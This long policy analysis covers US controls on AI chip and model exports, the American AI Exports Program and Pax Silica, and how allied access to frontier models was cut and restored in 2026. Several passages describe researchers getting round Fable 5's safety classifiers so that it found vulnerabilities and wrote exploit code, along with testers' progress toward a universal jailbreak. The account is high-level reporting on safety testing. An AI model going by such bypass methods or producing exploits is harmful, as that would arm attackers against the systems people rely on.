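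The limits applied to processing performance, so a newer chip used up more of a country's allowance than an older one. From 2025 through 2027, a middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in total under the general allowance, or twice that if its government signed a security arrangement with Washington. Orders below about 1,700 H100s per customer per year did not count toward the allowance. A company that passed American security vetting got its own, much larger allowance. By the end of 2027 it would have risen to about 320,000 H100s in a single country, still only a third of the one million in a frontier-scale cluster.

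The framework let American cloud companies get a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. It also introduced the first American export controls on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but made an exception for trusted companies operating in top-tier countries. An American developer could therefore have installed its best model in a data centre in Seoul without a licence, but the framework did not require it to do so.

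For a top-tier ally, then, the framework removed the risk that Washington would block a purchase, but only for as long as the rule lasted. It did not lower the price or shorten the wait.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule burdened American companies and did damage by treating dozens of friendly countries as second-class. Older chip controls remained, under which most European and East Asian allies need no licence for AI chips but the Gulf states do. A Polish buyer was better off after the withdrawal. But a government that had planned its data centres around its place in the top tier lost that place after four months, and the draft rule of March 2026 would have brought licences back for almost everyone.

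### From rationing to selling

In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, the packages are for allies and partners worldwide, and one purpose is to reduce reliance on systems from adversarial nations. Chosen projects could receive loans, guarantees and technical assistance. The order gave the department 90 days to set up a programme, and the law firm Baker Botts dates the formal launch to 21 October, the day of the deadline.

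Companies got the details in March 2026, when the Department of Commerce announced two kinds of business consortium that could take part in the American AI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes a "pre-set" consortium as a standing team that offers the whole AI stack to any suitable buyer, and an "on-demand" consortium as one that forms around a single deal and supplies only what that deal needs. The call for pre-set proposals opened on 1 April and closed on 30 June.

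The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires an American company without a foreign parent to lead each consortium. Foreign companies may join under conditions that vary by layer and are strictest for hardware and models. In the table, a "country of concern" is a legal category aimed mainly at China.

| Layer | Examples | Main condition |
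|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | At least 51% US content by value, as a presumption |
| Data | Pipelines and labelling systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51% American; for an open-weight model, an American company may instead deploy and support it |
| Security | Protection of models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
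| Applications | Software for health care, finance, defence or government | No supplier from a country of concern |

The condition that 51% of the hardware be US content is awkward for the allies that make the hardware. The notice defines US content by manufacturing in the United States and the associated inputs and services, so fabrication in Taiwan and memory from South Korea would seem to count towards the other 49%. Commerce treats the 51% as a presumption, so a consortium that falls short can still be accepted. The hardware layer also includes cloud services, which may make 51% easier to reach.

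The notice makes an exception for "National Champion Enterprises". A foreign company may be the main hardware supplier or provide the model, but only in a package for its own country and only if Commerce decides that this serves the American national interest. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of Mistral supplying the model for a package aimed at France, with American partners providing the hardware and infrastructure. For an ally with a decent AI company of its own, this is the most attractive part of the programme. The French government could get American financing help for a system that uses a French model. But Mistral could not use the exception to enter the German market, so it does little to help a European developer sell across Europe.

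### What the buyer is promised

Commerce designates the packages it selects, which gives the consortium behind each package one or more of four benefits. American officials can introduce the consortium to foreign governments, and may lobby for it, and they can present its package at official events. The consortium can also get priority when it seeks export licences or federal financing.

Quicker licensing could bring a foreign buyer's data centre into service sooner, and a poorer country might be unable to afford one without American credit. The buyer also knows that several US departments have looked at the package.

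None of it assures allies of supply. Under the notice, designation does not guarantee an export licence, financing or any other federal support. So Washington could list a package, recommend it to a foreign government and then refuse to license the hardware for export. Commerce may also back a rival consortium or a company outside the programme. It accepts no obligation to provide any specific form of support, even to the American companies, and the foreign buyer is not a party to the arrangement.

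Applicants must explain in their proposals who will build, own, operate and support the system, how they will secure it and what federal help they want. They do not have to offer a minimum quantity of compute, keep a service running for a set number of years, supply new models when American customers get them, or explain how they would treat foreign customers in a shortage. A buyer can negotiate for these things only with the companies, whose promises remain subject to whatever licence conditions Washington imposes.

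The Commerce Department could easily change this, because it judges each package against a broad idea of the national interest, not a fixed scoring formula. It could tell applicants that it will favor packages with a ten-year service commitment, or with equal treatment of American and allied customers when capacity runs short. The government could still intervene, but this would address some of the throttling that Leicht worries about.

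### 78 applications and 33 packages

In July the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. David Fogel, a Commerce official, called that three times the number expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But GPPi cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials had expected far more. Both accounts could be right, since Fogel's figure implies that the department expected only about 26.

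The Commerce Department made its first selections on 16 November 2026, choosing 33 consortia. By then the administration had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 lead companies, because several lead more than one consortium, and names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. The department had aimed to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, so even the last applicants should have had an answer in September. Officials had warned in July that they were short of staff.

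One of the winning packages shows how loosely "full-stack" can apply, since a package can include all five layers without giving the buyer control of any of them. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes how Salesforce, a business-software company, will sell AI agents that run on its own cloud architecture and use its own models along with other companies'. A ministry might find these agents very useful, but it would be renting a service, much like the API access that ranks lowest for security against a cutoff.

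The on-demand route, which opened for applications on 30 November, may suit allies better than the pre-set packages. Japan, for example, has little need for a bundle that includes data labelling and farming software. It might well want only guarded inference capacity for its government, which an on-demand consortium could offer. Under either route, the quality of the guarantee would depend on the contract.

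### An offer with a number in it

A week after the 33 selections, Qatar got a more definite commitment. Under the agreement announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The operators must control physical and remote access and check who their customers are, and the department will monitor them.

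Qatar, a country of about three million people, may thus import as many chips as three of the EU's planned gigafactories would hold. Spread over two years, that is 150,000 chips a year. If each counts as one H100, which probably understates its computing power, Qatar's annual imports would be a little over 1% of output under the illustrative cap, and more than twice what an ally of 50 million people would receive if governments divided chips according to existing compute.

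Commerce has gone further with Qatar than in the exports programme, where it promises no licences. But "up to 300,000" is a maximum, and the agreement does not require Nvidia or anyone else to sell Qatar any chips. The announcement also does not mention replacing the chips when they wear out. Two-thirds of them would fall under the arrangement in which Washington can tell an American operator to stop.

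Japan has no such number because, under the older controls, it does not need permission, so the difference does not mean that Washington favors Qatar over Japan. So far, Washington has used numbers to limit how much a country may buy, from the middle-tier allowances of January 2025 to the Gulf deals. An ally facing an output cap would need Washington to promise a minimum supply, and American officials have no recent practice in writing that kind of promise for AI chips.

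### Technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea

Closer allies have signed a different sort of agreement with the United States, called a Technology Prosperity Deal, which is a memorandum about cooperation in AI, quantum computing and other advanced technologies. Britain signed one in September 2025, during Trump's state visit, and Japan and South Korea signed theirs at the end of October.

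In the British memorandum, the two governments say they intend to work together on AI infrastructure and make it easier for researchers to get compute. The second aim could be part of an access guarantee, but the memorandum gives no quantity or date for it and does not extend it to companies or public services. The Japanese and South Korean memoranda put more weight on exports. They treat the two countries as partners that can help sell AI systems to other countries, which makes sense because Japanese and Korean firms contribute to the hardware. They also call for closer cooperation on keeping sensitive technology from those who might misuse it.

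The British technology memorandum was to take effect only alongside substantive progress on a separate trade agreement. In December 2025 Washington suspended the memorandum because it was unhappy with the trade talks, where the disputes included Britain's digital services tax and food safety rules.

British users kept their access to American models when the deal stalled, because that access came from contracts with companies, not from the memorandum. But the episode showed Britain that Washington was willing to hold up cooperation on AI to get its way on tax and food. A real guarantee of access with the same condition attached would give American negotiators something far more valuable to withhold.

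The quarrel did not shut Britain out of everything. In the same month as the suspension it became a founding signatory of Pax Silica.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to reduce dependence on China in the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Reports differ on its size, partly because governments have signed three different documents under its name. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, gives figures for the first two, and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories of the third.

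| Document | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Reliable supply chains |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 by August 2026 | Growth-friendly AI policy |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 at signing | Protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure |

Some counts of the parties differ even when each document is counted separately. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the State Department announced nine new parties to the original declaration at a summit in Washington on 25 June. A day later, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the department's own list has ten. The published list is the better evidence. GPPi notes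 that Germany and the EU were among those that joined that month.

Reports also conflicted in November. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relying on the *Financial Times*, put the total at nine governments. Combs's report lists ten, not including Taiwan, the home of TSMC: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

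The original declaration is mostly a statement of shared beliefs. Its signatories favour a trusted group of AI developers and suppliers, private investment and fewer "excessive dependencies". The drafters had China in mind, though a European official could apply that last phrase to American cloud companies. No signatory commits to supplying another with chips or models.

According to MLex, partner governments that sign the AI Opportunity Statement commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. That should help American companies sell in those countries, but it gives the countries no claim on what the companies produce.

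The San Francisco Declaration sets up five working groups to coordinate the defence of important technologies and infrastructure, without any immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department also launched a programme in August 2026 to speed up shipments of AI-related materials among allies.

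Pax Silica matters to a bargain that pairs a cap with guaranteed access mainly because of who attends. Japan, South Korea and the EU already discuss chip supply chains with American officials. Negotiating shares of a limited output would require most of the same people, but they would need a new mandate, and Taiwan would have to take part in some form.

### Genesis

The US government also controls some compute directly. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, combines the Energy Department's supercomputers for AI-based science. The government could offer allies time on these machines without having to persuade a company first.

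The department began with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, whose agreements it announced in December. Sofi points out that all of them are American. When he wrote in March 2026, America's AUKUS partners, Britain and Australia, had no comparable way to take part.

Sofi wants Congress to give allies the same route that American industry has. The Energy Department already uses research agreements that settle who owns the results and how each side protects its information. Under his plan, allied projects on agreed defence priorities would be approved in advance, while officials would review more exploratory work case by case and notify Congress of very large allocations of computing time. An Australian model trained on secret submarine data, for example, would stay under Australia's control, with technical safeguards against American access.

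He sees obstacles on both sides. The United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so both would have to vet each researcher. Australian start-ups that work for both banks and armed forces might lose more from American export rules than they gained from the computing time. The Australian government also has reason to wonder whether it would keep control of its data after a political falling-out.

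The proposal is narrow, but it is more concrete than the larger programmes because it would give two allies a defined procedure for getting time on government machines. It would not help an Australian hospital or bank, and the machines would still be in the United States.

### The dispute over the export strategy

The Foundation for American Innovation defends the export strategy partly by arguing that markets alone will not produce the right sales. Many foreign buyers struggle to judge AI's long-term value to them, it says, and sellers may pursue quick revenue, for example by supplying chips to national AI projects that will probably fail. It argues that American officials should first find out what an ally needs, and that the first successful projects could then serve as models for others.

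Much of this argument is sound. A country of ten million people that spends its AI budget on a third-rate national model has less money left to use AI in its schools and clinics. If output were capped, the chips would also be wasted. But the argument rests on the assumption that the buyer's main problem is getting a good system installed, and many governments are just as worried about keeping it.

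CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) focuses on that worry. In the American version of sovereign AI, a partner country decides how to configure a system and what rules govern its use, but the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control, even where a local firm operates the data center. Yet many countries took up the idea of sovereign AI because they feared Washington would change its rules, restrict access or use their dependence against them. CNAS thinks the offer might have seemed a reasonable compromise in calmer times, but tariff disputes and doubts about alliances have made it less appealing.

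The administration's own language has the same tension. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, speaks of sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" with the world. In the next sentence, he says he wants to cement America's position as the "indispensable engine" of advanced AI. These aims conflict because a partner does not have full control of its AI if it cannot do without the United States.

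Another complaint is that the programme may achieve very little. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could simply approve deals that industry would have made anyway, and they want the administration to use it as a tool of economic statecraft. Their criticism is persuasive for rich allies, since companies like Microsoft could already deal with the British government without the Commerce Department's help. The programme is more likely to make a difference where buyers lack credit or where a Chinese supplier is close to winning the contract.

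GPPi thinks the administration may have no settled plan, with some departments favouring promotion and others control, and Commerce leaving much of the strategy to industry. Or the programme may be a tool of aggressive trade policy. Washington could, for instance, let a country have restricted technology only if it bought American products for the rest of the stack too. GPPi suspects the truth is a mix of the two, and expects much of the effort to go into contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. Some European companies, including Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens, might profit from joining consortia.

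A firm supply commitment would answer part of CNAS's objection and serve the Foundation for American Innovation's purpose, because customers worried about losing access are more likely to buy from a supplier that cannot easily withdraw. It would also reduce Washington's leverage. GPPi expects any US administration to use access to advanced technology as both an incentive and a threat for as long as American AI companies stay ahead. Two months before GPPi published that judgement, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models and then lifted the restrictions.

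## What happened when allies' access was tested in 2026?

Allied users lost access to a frontier model once in 2026 because of a US government order, for less than three weeks. On other occasions they had to wait for models that Americans already had. No ally had a guarantee of access, so the US government broke no promise, but these events are the best evidence so far of how American officials and companies treat allies when a model looks dangerous.

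### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one 27-year-old flaw the model found, which let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Attackers could do great damage with such a tool, so Anthropic gave defenders access first. Its eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

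Anthropic chose these partners itself. For weeks the only known user outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere lobbied for access, or at least a briefing on what Anthropic had found.

By late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own use of Mythos. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).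 A small group of unauthorised users had also got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, which was a security reason for caution.

The worry about computing power is directly relevant to an output cap. Leicht's second danger was that a supplier would throttle foreign customers to keep capacity for use at home. Here officials reportedly wanted the government served first, even though chip production was still growing fast. Anthropic may well have had enough capacity for another 70 organisations, but it had less to spare for the public. When it released a related model to everyone in June, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity not to. Under a cap, Anthropic might have to serve US agencies before foreign customers such as a Japanese bank.

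The objection did not last, and on 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company worked closely with the US government and others for several weeks before the decision. The Financial Times' sources named fourteen of the countries, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan. The list of new members included Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory for AI chips, as well as NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each organisation still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

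The same day, the White House published an executive order on frontier AI that asked companies to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of government testing before general release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the government would get its preview before any other trusted partner, and that a classified threshold determines which models qualify. An ally therefore cannot tell in advance whether a model it is waiting for will go through this process.

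### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, the version for everyone, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Such requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. More than 95% of early sessions involved no such switch. Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic said it would admit more users "in consultation with the US government".

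For three days, ordinary users in allied countries had nearly the same access to frontier AI as users in the US. An engineer in Osaka could use Fable 5 on the same day as one in Ohio, at the same price and with the same capabilities.

On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It made no exemption for allies, so a Dutch power company faced the same ban as a Russian intelligence agency. The Biden administration's framework, by contrast, had let trusted companies in top-tier countries hold the weights of American models. Lutnick's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the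 concern, and the government had not published the order when lawyers discussed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Lutnick's directive allowed Americans at home to keep using the models, but Anthropic had little choice but to switch off both for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking users abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the US, such as a French programmer working in Chicago. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

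The shutdown affected only the newest models. Anthropic's other models kept running, so a company that had used Opus 4.8 at the start of June could carry on as before. Some Glasswing members could also still use the older Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Techzine. Few customers could have built anything important on Fable 5 in three days, so the episode showed how fast Washington could stop a model, but little about how much a cutoff would harm a country that relied on one.

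The episode also supports two of the judgements about the different forms of access. API access did vanish within hours. Washington could not have switched off a copy of the weights on an ally's isolated machines in this way, although the order would have made it illegal for Anthropic to keep supplying updates.

### The argument over the flaw

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

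In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters account in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The administration also maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

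Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. On the night of the shutdown, it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and said the supposed bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults. In tests Anthropic then ran, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried produced the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

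If a Chinese model could already do this, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would not have denied the Chinese armed forces the ability that Amazon had demonstrated. Anthropic's argument is much stronger on that narrow point. But officials could reasonably worry about what someone might find next. Anthropic itself expected testers to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. When it launched Fable 5, it disclosed that Britain's AISI had made progress towards one in brief testing.

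Anthropic's fix was technical and fairly modest. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine programming. The Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the government had to withdraw the model before examining the problem. Anthropic also offered US officials expanded early access to future models, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power.

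### Who regained which model

While the ban lasted, more than a hundred executives at American customers, including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Lutnick to lift it because it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

Lutnick relented in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100, all of them American. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but his letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

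| Users | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The public, in the United States and abroad | Back on 1 July through Anthropic's own services; no fixed date for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | Never had it |
| More than 100 listed US companies and agencies | Back on 1 July | Allowed from 26 June; restored by 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Allowed from 30 June | Allowed from 26 June |
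| Glasswing partners abroad, and American ones not on the list | Back on 1 July | Still waiting on 30 June |
| ENISA | Back on 1 July, as for the public | Testing it by 10 September |

Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored both models, but Mythos 5 was still not available to everyone. That day an EU spokesman said the bloc was looking forward to more intensive talks with the company about getting access to it, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the directive removed that access days later.

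The EU confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was 72 days after Lutnick lifted the controls. Washington may not have caused all of the delay, since the EU was also negotiating with Anthropic. Having a second supplier helped, because ENISA had meanwhile obtained OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

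The version without cybersecurity safeguards came back first, and only to Americans. That makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model. Restoring American access also removed much of the domestic pressure for a quick settlement. On 12 June the government could not cut off allies without also cutting off Google and Adobe, which had lobbyists in Washington. Once there was a list, American firms could go back to work while foreign ones waited.

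### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first concession, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a short list of government-approved partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI had been asked to limit the release to vetted partners. Although this was a request rather than a directive, few companies would have felt free to refuse after what had just happened to Anthropic. According to Axios, OpenAI did complain that the government's reviews were unsustainable.

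This time allied customers had to wait for a new model, GPT-5.6, rather than losing one they already used. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters to a travel agency, but a bank's security team may need the new model before attackers get something similar. In June Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, so a two-month wait could use up a sixth to a third of a defender's head start.

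The restriction also exposed a weakness in the advice to buy from several suppliers. In the last days of June, allied customers could get neither Anthropic's best model nor OpenAI's, because the US government had intervened with both companies. The companies' older models were still available, and the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. Buyers would have needed a supplier outside the United States to be protected from the US government's decisions as well as a single company's.

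Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to restrict access before the US government did. On the day Fable 5 came out, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how both companies were choosing which defenders could use their most capable security models. Anthropic did this through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak, so an ally that wanted access to these models had to persuade the company that made them.

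By July, access apparently also depended on the White House. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of CNBC's story). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) connects the change to Gold Eagle, a government programme that the White House describes as voluntary.

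The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The government does not need a formal power of approval if it can cause serious problems for a company that ignores its suggestions. OpenAI had held back GPT-5.6 without any export control order.

Companies on the resulting "trusted partner" list can use the most advanced models before the public does. People outside the administration did not know how to get onto the list, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The White House completed its voluntary testing rules in August but still had not released them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

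Secret criteria are a particular problem for allies. If Washington published its conditions, South Korea could tighten its vetting of staff or require its companies to remove Chinese equipment, and then expect admission. Governments discussed a trusted-partner scheme for countries at the G7 summit in June, but the meeting produced nothing conclusive, according to RUSI. An access guarantee would need published conditions and a way for allies to appeal rejections by American officials.

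### Britain's testers

In September the White House ordered American AI companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted access to its new Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the administration had reversed the order after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This account comes from *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which draws on reports in the *Telegraph* and the *Guardian*.

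AISI tests models before their release, so British companies and the public could keep using the models already on sale during the dispute. But for about a month, Britain lost the chance to find out about upcoming models and warn its banks and power companies. The damage was even smaller if the White House only wanted American testers to go first, as the June executive order already envisaged.

The decision is still puzzling on security grounds. AISI had been the first known foreign user of Mythos. It had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards and was the tester that had made some headway against them. If officials were worried about undiscovered jailbreaks, they had reason to want AISI to start testing as early as possible. Neither the institute's record of useful work nor Britain's status as a founding signatory of Pax Silica prevented the order.

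On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded verification programme with three levels of access and moved existing Glasswing members into one of them. Security teams can apply to join. The latest version of Mythos, 5.2, is open only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An allied power company can now apply through a regular procedure, but Anthropic's approval would not protect it from another government order.

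### Security or politics?

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor when the June directive arrived. Earlier in the year the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time an American company had received that designation, and the two were fighting over it in court. On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The dispute also affected US intelligence. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

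RUSI interprets the directive partly as making a public example of Anthropic to show what Washington can do to an AI company. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because the administration also held up GPT-5.6 and had no comparable feud with OpenAI. According to Semafor, officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to foreign Glasswing members too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

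Security concerns alone don't easily explain why the order was so broad. A government worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence could have barred users in those countries, or required better checks on customers, without cutting off Australia. Haste probably explains some of the breadth. Export controls are imprecise, and officials were making up the rules for frontier models as they went along.

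Political aims were easier to see once the crisis had passed. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Trump, asked about allies' access, said that the United States was leading everybody by a lot and that Europe was losing its way entrepreneurially. Neither remark proves that either man meant to use access as a bargaining tool. But the motive matters to allies, because an ally can address a security concern, for example by vetting its users more carefully, while vetting won't help if the real complaint is about its energy policy.

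### How much comfort should allies take?

An ally can make a decent case for trusting Washington. A specific flaw prompted the ban on Fable 5, and the government lifted the ban after 18 days, once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw. Britain waited about a month and the EU about three months, but both got the access they wanted. The companies were on the allies' side throughout, since Anthropic was trying to bring in more foreign partners and its customers campaigned to have the ban lifted. There is no sign that officials demanded a trade concession for restoring any of these models. Ordinary use, which matters most to an economy, was interrupted only once that year.

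Chatham House was more critical of the reversals. It expected many companies and allies to welcome the restored access, but argued that such changeable policy did not benefit security and was bad for investors. For an ally this is the stronger point, because a government planning its hospitals or air defences around American AI has to prepare for the next order without knowing what will trigger it. In June it would have had no time to prepare, and being an ally would not have exempted it.

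The short duration is also weaker evidence than it seems. American companies lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and their complaints gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones in June, but a company that verified its customers' nationality and location could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans at home. Allied users would then have to rely on their own governments' influence, as the EU and Britain did later in the year. Those cases took longer to resolve.

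A cap on chip output would leave an excluded ally with fewer alternatives. It would also weaken Washington's motive to restore access, because American agencies and companies would have a use for any capacity freed by the ally's exclusion.

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". When the Commerce Department lifted the controls four days later, it kept the power to restrict access again. An ally that wanted a dependable guarantee would first have to find out whether American law allows anyone to give up that power.

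## Could US law make a promise of access binding?

Congress could make it harder to cut an ally off from American AI, but no president or Congress can permanently give up the power to do so. A later president could break an earlier one's promise not to use that power, and a later Congress could repeal any law restricting it. An ally should therefore judge a legal guarantee by how long it would take to undo and what the ally could claim afterwards.

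### How the June directive worked

The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best guide to what a guarantee would have to restrain. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, a company can normally look up its product and destination in published lists to see whether it needs a licence. BIS can also bypass the lists by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now requires a licence.

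The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), but June 2026 was the first time the government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The letter formally imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban, so Commerce could have licensed allied users the same evening. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, examines the text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia. The essay finds the use of that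 regulation odd, because the letter covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. An allied government could not have learned from the letter how to regain access.

### Is using a model an export?

The letter applied to sending the models abroad and to "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows restricted source code to a French colleague, the regulations treat it as an export to France.

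But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy of it. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, judged the government's authority at least plausible on its face. He thinks it is clearest for the weights, which are the technology itself, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers. Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. He is much less sure about access itself, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed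 about whether they could.

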